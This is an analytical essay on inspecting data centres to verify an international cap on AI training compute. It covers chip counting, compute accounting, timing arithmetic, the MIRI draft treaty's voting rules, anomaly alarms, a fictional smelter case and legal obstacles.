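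Baker and colleagues consider such inspections only a supplement to other methods, because somebody has to find a suspect site before anyone can inspect it. One of their main methods is tracking chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings. The two approaches can support each other, since a warehouse with new cooling towers would be much more suspicious if 10,000 chips had recently gone missing from the records.

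Once inspectors reach a site, they can look for several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power lines and cooling plant | The site could run many chips | Usually years |
| Chips and network wiring | How much computing the site could do, and whether the chips could train a model together | Until someone removes them, which is slow at a large site |
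| Electricity records | When the site was busy and how much power it used | As long as the utility keeps them |
| Logs | Which jobs ran, when and for whom | Until the operator deletes them |
| Stored snapshots of a model | What the operator trained, and roughly how much computation it took | Until the operator deletes them, though copies may survive elsewhere |
| Running work | What the chips are doing now | Until the operator stops it |

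The most revealing evidence of training is also the easiest to destroy. During training, operators regularly save snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors could use these snapshots and the training data to estimate how much computation the run used. A common rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 2.4 trillion training tokens would therefore have taken about 10²⁴ FLOP.

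At two bytes per weight, the finished model would take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If inspectors at the gate could search trucks but not people, as in a chemical weapons inspection, they could stop a truckload of chips from leaving, but someone could still walk out with the model.

### A run that ends before the inspectors arrive

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. In training it might average 40% of that, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. In a day, which has 86,400 seconds, it would do

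0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how long different runs would take if the work divided perfectly among the chips.

| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9½ months |

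These times are probably slightly too long. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach about 50% utilisation in training, which would cut the 29 days to 23. Newer chips are also faster than the H100.

A chemical weapons challenge inspection can take five days from formal notice to access. In that time, a site with about 5,800 H100s could start and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with about 22,000 could do the same within the 32 hours' notice under New START.

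An operator could also divide the run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, and inspectors at one of them would see only part of it. This is a good reason to monitor fairly small data centres as well as large ones.

Inspectors who arrived at a large data centre after five days would probably still find the chips there. Ten thousand H100s usually sit in about 1,250 servers, with heavy cabling between them. A state might manage to remove them in time, but it would need many trucks and would leave behind a building with far more power and cooling than an ordinary warehouse needs. A five-day delay is therefore tolerable if inspectors are looking for a large undeclared site, but much too long if they are looking for a container of 100 chips, which one truck could take away.

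At a declared site, records made before a suspicion arises would help inspectors more than getting there faster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a time for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The other side would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. If a question arose later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. It could still delete its files, but if it replaced them with invented ones, the hashes would not match. The proposal does not cover undeclared sites, where nobody would have installed the recording equipment.

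Privacy rules could limit how long such records are kept. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might store sensitive data for only a short time, perhaps days, especially if checks find nothing wrong. With five days between notice and access, an operator could then delete the evidence before inspectors saw it, without breaking the rules. A request for an inspection should therefore suspend all routine deletion at the site.

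A higher cap would make inspections much easier to time. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take most of a year even on 100,000 H100s, so inspectors would have many chances to arrive during the run. But a higher cap would also permit much more powerful models.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start by counting the servers, opening a random sample and comparing the chips' serial numbers with the state's declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to counting weapons in arms control inspections. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if states gave them access. Inspectors could also install cameras to show whether anyone later removed chips.

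A count can reveal missing chips as well as extra ones. If a state declared 10,000 chips at a site and inspectors found 8,000, the other 2,000 might be at a hidden site, or the operator might have scrapped them. The obvious next step would be to ask for disposal records.

Inspectors could tell from the wiring whether the chips could efficiently train a large model together. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training. Inference, which means using a finished model to answer users' questions, needs much less traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together.

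Limiting connection speeds is one of the more promising ideas for a low cap on training, because inspectors could check cables and switches without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. It would not suit a site allowed to train models below the cap, since that training also needs fast connections.

Inspectors could also interview the staff. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for a version of Gemini. These numbers leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a government could use a small group of loyal employees and AI may reduce the number of people who need to know about a run. Interviews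 would probably be most useful for establishing simple facts that inspectors could check, such as when the servers arrived and who delivered them.

### Checking the work

At a declared site, inspectors would have to check whether the operator's declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version, inspectors assume that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently and then look for leftover chip time.

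Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s has been busy for 30 days, which makes 300,000 chip-days. The operator declares jobs totalling 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, those jobs would take about 260,000 chip-days. The remaining 40,000 would be more than enough for a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

But if the chips averaged only 35%, the same jobs would take about 298,000 chip-days and almost nothing would be left over. Inspectors would need to know which figure was right. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest comparing the site with similar ones and modelling each job in detail. The inspectors could also help an honest but inefficient operator become more efficient, so that waste no longer looked like cheating.

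A low cap makes the accounting problem worse. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that keeps thousands of chips busy for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 1% of a month's computing, so the accounts would need a margin of error below 1% to reveal it. It would make sense for any agreement that relied on accounting to enforce such a low cap to exclude very large sites or restrict their wiring.

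Power records can help narrow the estimate. Sensors on the servers would show when chips were active, and the pattern of power use might show whether a job was the one the operator had declared. A meter for the whole site would be less useful, because a forbidden run might replace legal work and leave the total unchanged.

Inspectors also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, by power use alone. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify one as the other. Programs that also use other measurements have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when users cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested these programs against users who try to fool them.

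Inspectors could check the declared jobs by re-running part of them. They would pick two consecutive snapshots from a training run, start from the earlier one with the same data and code, and see whether the result approximately matched the later one. If the operator had used the chips for something else and invented part of the record, the two might not match.

Inspectors can detect a falsified record of a run by re-running a fairly small sample of it. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the operator has falsified 5% of them. If re-running a false segment always exposes it, re-running 60 segments chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. For a declared run of 10²⁴ FLOP, this would take about 1,700 chip-days, or 17 days on 100 H100s.

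In practice a false segment might pass. Results can vary slightly even when everyone is honest, so inspectors have to allow some difference. A skilled operator could also design a false record to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list further checks, such as requiring the training data to be in a verifiably random order, but say it remains unclear which combination would be enough.

An unexplained gap in the accounts would therefore be weak evidence of a violation until inspectors had ruled out ordinary inefficiency and errors. Baker and colleagues propose first requesting clarification, then examining a larger sample from the suspicious part of the site. If the gap remained, it would be stronger evidence of a violation.

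### What inspectors could use today

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of development. Some of the parts needed to check a declared site are much further developed than others.

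| Method | The authors' estimate |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible immediately with access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little preparation needed, but effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Power monitoring to detect heavy computing | Ready now (Ansari) |
| Recognising AI training from power use and other signals | Ready where users cooperate; more engineering needed where they do not (Ansari) |
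| Re-running a sample of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust and better tests for false records (Baker and colleagues) |
| A secure monitoring processor added to existing chips | One version could take less than two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside new chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then four more to spread widely (Ansari, citing earlier work) |

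Some chips already count their own operations. The H100's designers meant its counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an operator who wants to cheat. Security features in chips also have a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data during computation. Until chips are much more secure, a government should not rely on a rival's chips for accurate records of their own use.

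Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who could read the code and watch the jobs run would have less need for sensors and special processors, but most operators would refuse them that access.

### Protecting the model from the inspectors

A data centre's secrets are unusually easy to steal. An inspector who learns a secret reactor design at a chemical plant still has to build the reactor, but anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on suitable chips. The site may also hold training code, customers' medical records or classified intelligence.

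The managed access used in chemical weapons inspections would probably be enough for a simple count of chips. Staff could switch off screens, cover equipment unrelated to AI and escort the inspectors. The inspectors would need serial numbers and a look at the wiring, but not the data on the chips. A state that used an undeclared site for secret military work might still object to revealing how many chips it had, but if the agreement required it to declare them, the inspectors would be there to establish that number.

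Re-running jobs is much more sensitive because it requires the weights, code and data. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides can verify, and simple monitoring devices at the inspected sites. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which each side controls the part that matters most to it.

The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the computers in the trusted centre, so that it could believe the results. The inspected side would control the building around them, block radio signals, check people for storage devices when they left and supervise what appeared on the screens. It would then send in the model, data and code, and the computers would re-run the chosen segments. Only a small, agreed amount of information could leave, perhaps just whether each segment had passed.

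Limiting the tests to yes-or-no answers would protect a large model well. A 140-gigabyte model contains more than a trillion bits, and each answer reveals at most one. Even a million answers would carry less than a millionth of the model's information. A new training method would be harder to protect, because an engineer might be able to describe it in a few sentences. Both sides should therefore agree in advance on which tests the computers may run.

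Short answers can also hide mistakes, as they can with the OPCW's chemical analysis software. A trusted data centre could reduce this problem by first running jobs with known results, including some deliberately false ones. If it passed the false ones, neither side should rely on it.

Customer data needs other precautions. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own records and supply them when asked. Operators could also store only a small sample, as long as the inspecting side chose it using hashes, without seeing the contents. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

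Chip designs create a more difficult conflict. To re-run a job exactly, the trusted centre might need the inspected country's own chips, and the inspectors might fear that the designers had built in a way to falsify the result. They could take apart a random sample and examine the layers under an electron microscope, but this would expose the design. Alternatively, the operator could convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips. That would protect the design, but the results might not match exactly, so the test would have to allow larger differences.

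### The spying objection

Some governments would still see the inspectors as spies, as the Soviet Union did for decades. A visit could reveal a data centre's location to an enemy who might later bomb it. Monitoring devices might secretly transmit data or damage the computers, and even a device built in good faith might have a flaw that a third country could exploit.

Baker and colleagues respond to the worry about disclosing locations by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The worry is also weak for a very large data centre, because satellites can already see it. It is more reasonable for a small site, especially one protected only by its secret location.

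To guard against hidden functions, Baker and colleagues would have all sides use the same simple, openly published designs for monitoring devices. The inspected state could take apart a random sample of the devices and keep the rest disconnected from the internet. Inspectors would read the records on site under supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. These precautions would make spying harder, but Baker and colleagues admit that carrying them out would be challenging.

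Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. They may, but a government deciding today whether to admit inspectors would have to rely on equipment that engineers have not yet built or properly tested. It would be justified in being cautious about giving inspectors a model's weights, but would have much less reason to refuse to let them count its chips.

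Rivals could test a trusted data centre before agreeing on any cap. The operator could supply an old model it would not mind losing. One team could try to steal the model, and another could try to get a false training record past the tests.

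## Who should be able to order a data-centre inspection, and under what limits?

The most specific rules proposed for inspecting data centres come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work on AI smarter than humans. One version of MIRI's draft treaty would let a council of fifteen states order an inspection by majority vote. The other would require both the United States and China to agree, even if one of them was the suspect.

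### The terms of the MIRI draft

The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create an international agency to enforce a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states.

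If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* would let any party request a challenge inspection. The council could also propose one after the agency's analysts had studied the available intelligence. Once a majority of the council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the accuser would have to accept the inspectors. No country would have to host more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless a council majority changed the limit.

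Access within 24 hours would greatly improve on the five days that a chemical weapons inspection can take. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s lasts about three days, so inspectors could arrive before it ended. But the 24 hours begin only when the agency calls for the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for the council's vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its council 12 hours, and an AI agreement would need a similar limit.

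The right to search people is also useful, because a finished model can fit on a pocket-sized drive. But a model can also be sent over the network, and at 10 gigabits a second, a 140-gigabyte model would take less than two minutes to transfer. Scher and Thiergart think a data centre's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to watch the gates if both sides could monitor them, and that joint monitoring of network traffic might be desirable too. During the 24 hours, the operator should have to record that traffic and stop deleting files.

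Requiring both sides to accept the inspectors could let a host stall by rejecting every name. The draft requires the agency to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would solve the problem if a host could remove names only before a request arrived. Filling the lists might be harder. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

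The MIRI draft has both a limit of 20 a year and a vote, which is oddly cautious. The INF Treaty and New START had quotas but no vote, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a vote but no quota. The draft's limit applies to the host rather than to each accuser, so countries friendly to the host could use up some of the 20 with harmless requests. A separate allowance for each pair of countries would prevent that.

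### When the suspect has a vote

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the second version, which keeps the training cap but gives much more power to the United States and China.

| | Book's web version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states | The United States and China, with room for others |
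| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Who inspects | Officials of the new agency | The parties, with a technical body coordinating |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |

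MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that the two-member council would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously. If the United States suspected a site in China, China would have to vote for the inspection. Adding members would not help, because each new member would also have a veto. The council could delegate decisions to the technical body, but either power could still veto them. Challenge inspections would therefore work only against third countries that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to protect.

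Scher and colleagues have practical reasons for this design. No agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security. The two countries would also gather their own intelligence and keep inspectors at each other's declared training sites. But the veto is most harmful at undeclared sites, where there are no resident inspectors and challenge inspections are most useful.

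The accuser would still have some leverage. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could penalise it without using force, by withholding approval for medium-sized Chinese training runs and vetoing chip transfers. But China could retaliate in the same way, and the two might soon shut down all the training that the agreement was supposed to permit.

The 15-member council is better but still gives the suspect a good chance of blocking an inspection. An American request to inspect a site in China would need eight votes. China, Russia and six governments that preferred not to choose between the great powers could stop it by abstaining. Under a red-light rule copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention, 12 members would have to vote against the inspection to stop it, and the United States and China could not take part. The inspection would go ahead if any two of the other 13 members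 abstained.

For a council of two, the simplest rule would be to let each country order a fixed number of inspections a year without a vote, as under New START. The paper's emergency procedure could also be adapted. It lets the technical body's director change the training limits immediately, and the change lasts thirty days before it needs the council's approval. If the director could order inspections in the same way, the inspectors would finish before anyone could veto them.

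Washington and Moscow accepted inspection quotas only for sites they had declared, so accepting quotas for undeclared sites would be a larger concession for two rivals. They would accept a small quota, perhaps three or four visits a year, more easily than a quota of 20.

### Alarms instead of accusers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in monitoring data automatically trigger inspections, so that no government has to accuse another. Their monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that operators supply voluntarily. States could still request visits, and the largest sites would receive routine ones.

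The proposal leaves open how sensitive the alarm should be. Suppose the network monitors 2,000 large electricity users, four of which are hiding forbidden data centres. A sensitive alarm might detect 90% of the hidden sites in a year but also go off at 5% of the innocent ones, producing about 103 alarms, of which three or four would be genuine. A stricter alarm might detect 60% of the hidden sites and go off at 0.5% of the innocent ones, producing about 12 alarms, of which two or three would be genuine.

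The stricter alarm looks better, though some false alarms are useful. Frequent visits look less like accusations, as with the IAEA's complementary access, but a hundred visits a year to smelters and steelworks would be too many. It would make sense for an alarm to trigger questions first, and a visit only if the answers were inadequate. An electricity bill and a few invoices could settle most false alarms.

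Governments would argue over the power level that triggers an alarm. A country with many data centres would set off more alarms than its rivals, so it would want a higher threshold. Publishing the threshold would also help cheats. If it were 20 megawatts, a state could build five sites of 15 megawatts each. But if only the agency knew the threshold, a suspected state could not check whether it had really crossed it. One compromise would be for the agency to give every party a sealed copy in advance, to be opened after an alarm, and then set a new threshold. Random visits to sites below the threshold would make it harder to exploit.

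The suspected state would also supply much of the data. Its utilities would report the grid figures, and its operators could stop volunteering measurements. The agency should therefore treat a sudden gap in the data as an anomaly too, and compare the reported figures with satellite images and chip sales.

An automatic alarm cannot force a host state to admit inspectors, as North Korea showed in 1993 when it refused the IAEA. The alarm would help more with a state that was innocent but proud, because its government could admit inspectors under a standard procedure without seeming to give in to a rival.

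### An unexplained hundred megawatts

A clarification body for AI would have plenty of work before anyone suspected a violation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states would register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The body could compare these declarations with chip sales. It could also settle technical questions, such as how to count an unusual chip or prove that a broken one was destroyed, much as the Standing Consultative Commission agreed on how to scrap missile launchers.

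Both versions of the draft give a suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it, compared with ten days to answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* explains that the drafters chose a shorter deadline because digital developments spread quickly, and that even five days may be too long.

Suppose the invented rivals Arvania and Belmark have joined such an agreement and set up a joint commission. Grid data show that a closed aluminium smelter in Belmark has started drawing 100 megawatts again, and satellite photographs show rows of new chillers beside it. A smelter is a good place to hide a data centre because it already has heavy power lines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it. A hundred megawatts would power about 100,000 H100s,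 which could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

The commission asks Belmark how much metal the plant has produced since it restarted, who supplied the ore, what the chillers cool, and whether any notice of a chip transfer names the site.

Belmark replies that the owner is making aluminium again, and offers electricity bills, delivery notes and sales invoices. The invoices show 60 tonnes a day. Smelting a tonne takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so the metal accounts for

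60 × 14 ÷ 24 = 35 megawatts.

The other 65 megawatts could run about 65,000 H100s. At a closed technical session, Belmark's delegates say that a tenant is using part of the building to run climate simulations for a customer abroad, and that the tenant's paperwork is late. This may well be true, but nobody gave notice of moving chips there, and the records do not show how many there are. The commission's staff then order a visit.

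| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The alarm goes off; the commission sends its questions and tells Belmark to preserve all data at the site |
| 1½ | Deadline for Belmark to acknowledge the questions |
| 5 | Belmark sends its records |
| 6 | The technical session leaves 65 megawatts unexplained, and the staff order a visit |
| 7 | Inspectors enter |

The commission needs to agree in advance on how much unexplained power use justifies a visit. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would not work, because 16 H100s use only about 16 kilowatts. An error of 1% in the records of a 100-megawatt site would be 1 megawatt, enough for 1,000 chips. A reasonable rule would be to order a visit if the unexplained power could run more than 1,000 H100s and the state had no further records that could explain it. Someone could then hide a few hundred chips in a working smelter, but power records would not reveal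 those anyway.

Seven days is too long to catch a training run in progress, because 65,000 H100s could complete fifteen runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. It is short enough for inspectors to find the chips, which would themselves be a violation because Belmark never declared them. Belmark could also settle the matter on the first day by inviting someone inside, since a visitor could tell molten aluminium from server racks in minutes. The commission should offer Belmark that option in its first message.

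### Private owners and foreign customers

The smelter and the servers probably belong to companies, which have not signed the treaty, so the government has to make them comply. Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres in private hands and cite American precedents for monitoring them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals without government inspectors present. But these inspectors are American officials, and a company might object much more strongly to Chinese ones. The better precedent is the 1998 law that opened American chemical plants to international inspectors, although it lets the President refuse them.

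Owners of small groups of chips might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. They also point out that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation.

American law would make some inspections easier than others. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, but said a judge could grant one under a neutral plan for choosing sites, without evidence of a particular violation. Random visits would fit that reasoning well, and visits triggered by a fixed alarm might also fit. A challenge inspection based on a rival's suspicion would be harder to justify, and for chemical weapons it could require a criminal warrant.

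Congress could reduce the difficulty by requiring a licence to run a large group of AI chips and making consent to inspections a condition of the licence. A secret site would not have given that consent, but running it without a licence would be a crime, so evidence that the chips existed could support a warrant. With only 24 hours to grant access, the government would need judges on call. If a court refused the warrant, the United States would have to offer the other side another way to settle the doubt, such as metered power data or a view of the building from the loading dock.

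Scher and colleagues would let people in countries outside the agreement rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring the chips, though members could ban such rentals if necessary. Their proposed ban on dangerous research would apply to all three states if a company in one country had an employee in a second who operated chips in a third.

For an inspection, the host state is the most practical party to hold responsible, because it controls the building. Belmark could open the server hall but might have no power to make a foreign customer explain its code. Large rental contracts should therefore include consent to inspection, and the operator should suspend any customer who will not explain its work. Customers with sensitive data could have their jobs re-run in a data centre that both sides trust.

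### What a refusal should trigger

A refusal does not prove a violation, but if refusing cost nothing, no guilty state would ever admit inspectors.

Under both versions of the MIRI draft, the council could respond to a violation by ordering extra monitoring, making the state give up hardware or calling for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres. In the two-member council, China would presumably have to agree before the council could find China in violation.

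However, neither country would need the council's permission to attack, so the United States might be free to bomb a Chinese data centre but unable to order an inspection of it. The draft lets a state take protective actions on its own if it has credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the state should try sanctions and diplomacy first. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could probably block any criticism because the council decides by consensus.

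Scher and colleagues argue, reasonably, that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and that no agreement can stop a state from protecting itself. But a treaty should make it easier to inspect a building than to destroy it, partly because a strike destroys the evidence, as it did at al-Shifa.

If a site refused an inspection, the best first response would be to switch it off. The paper already requires this for chips at declared sites if the technical body cannot verify their use, and the same rule could apply to any site that turned inspectors away. The shutdown would halt any prohibited training run, and an innocent owner would have a strong reason to admit inspectors because it would lose money every day. The other side could confirm the shutdown of a large site from outside, since a load of 100 megawatts would disappear from the grid data and the building would cool down.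 Nobody would have to declare a violation, and the owner could switch everything back on after the inspection.

A shutdown would not work as well at a small site, where outsiders could not easily tell whether the power was off. A guilty state might also accept the shutdown and use the time to remove evidence, so officials would have to keep watching the gates. If the host also refused to switch the site off, the other members could stop all deliveries of AI chips to it and then impose sanctions.

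### Starting with a few racks

States are unlikely to accept all this at once. The IAEA did not have a model agreement for its inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts trial inspections of data centres in the fifth phase of its plan and calls full inspections a long-term goal. The trials would cover only the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks and check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment.

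Scher and colleagues also propose working up to inspections. The United States and China would first track their own chips and open a secure channel between officials. They would then exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other before large training runs. After that they would test ways of verifying how chips are used.

Once the agreement took effect, the pace would be much faster. Monitoring would begin on the first day at every site with more than 10,000 H100s, by the tenth day at sites with more than 1,000, and by the hundredth at sites with more than 100. The remaining sites could take two years. Teams that had never practised together would struggle to keep to this schedule, so there is a strong case for starting trials long before a treaty. Each country could begin by opening one old commercial data centre and letting the other choose twenty racks.

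The American and Chinese governments have recently begun to talk about AI risks, but not publicly about inspections. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of it. Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Xinhua's list of AI terms does not include visits to data centres.

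MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become a negotiation like those over arms control. That is probably wise for now, because a demand for inspections could end the talks. But officials could already use the incident channel to ask about an unexplained 100-megawatt site, and a reciprocal visit to look at a few racks would fit within an exchange of technical practices.
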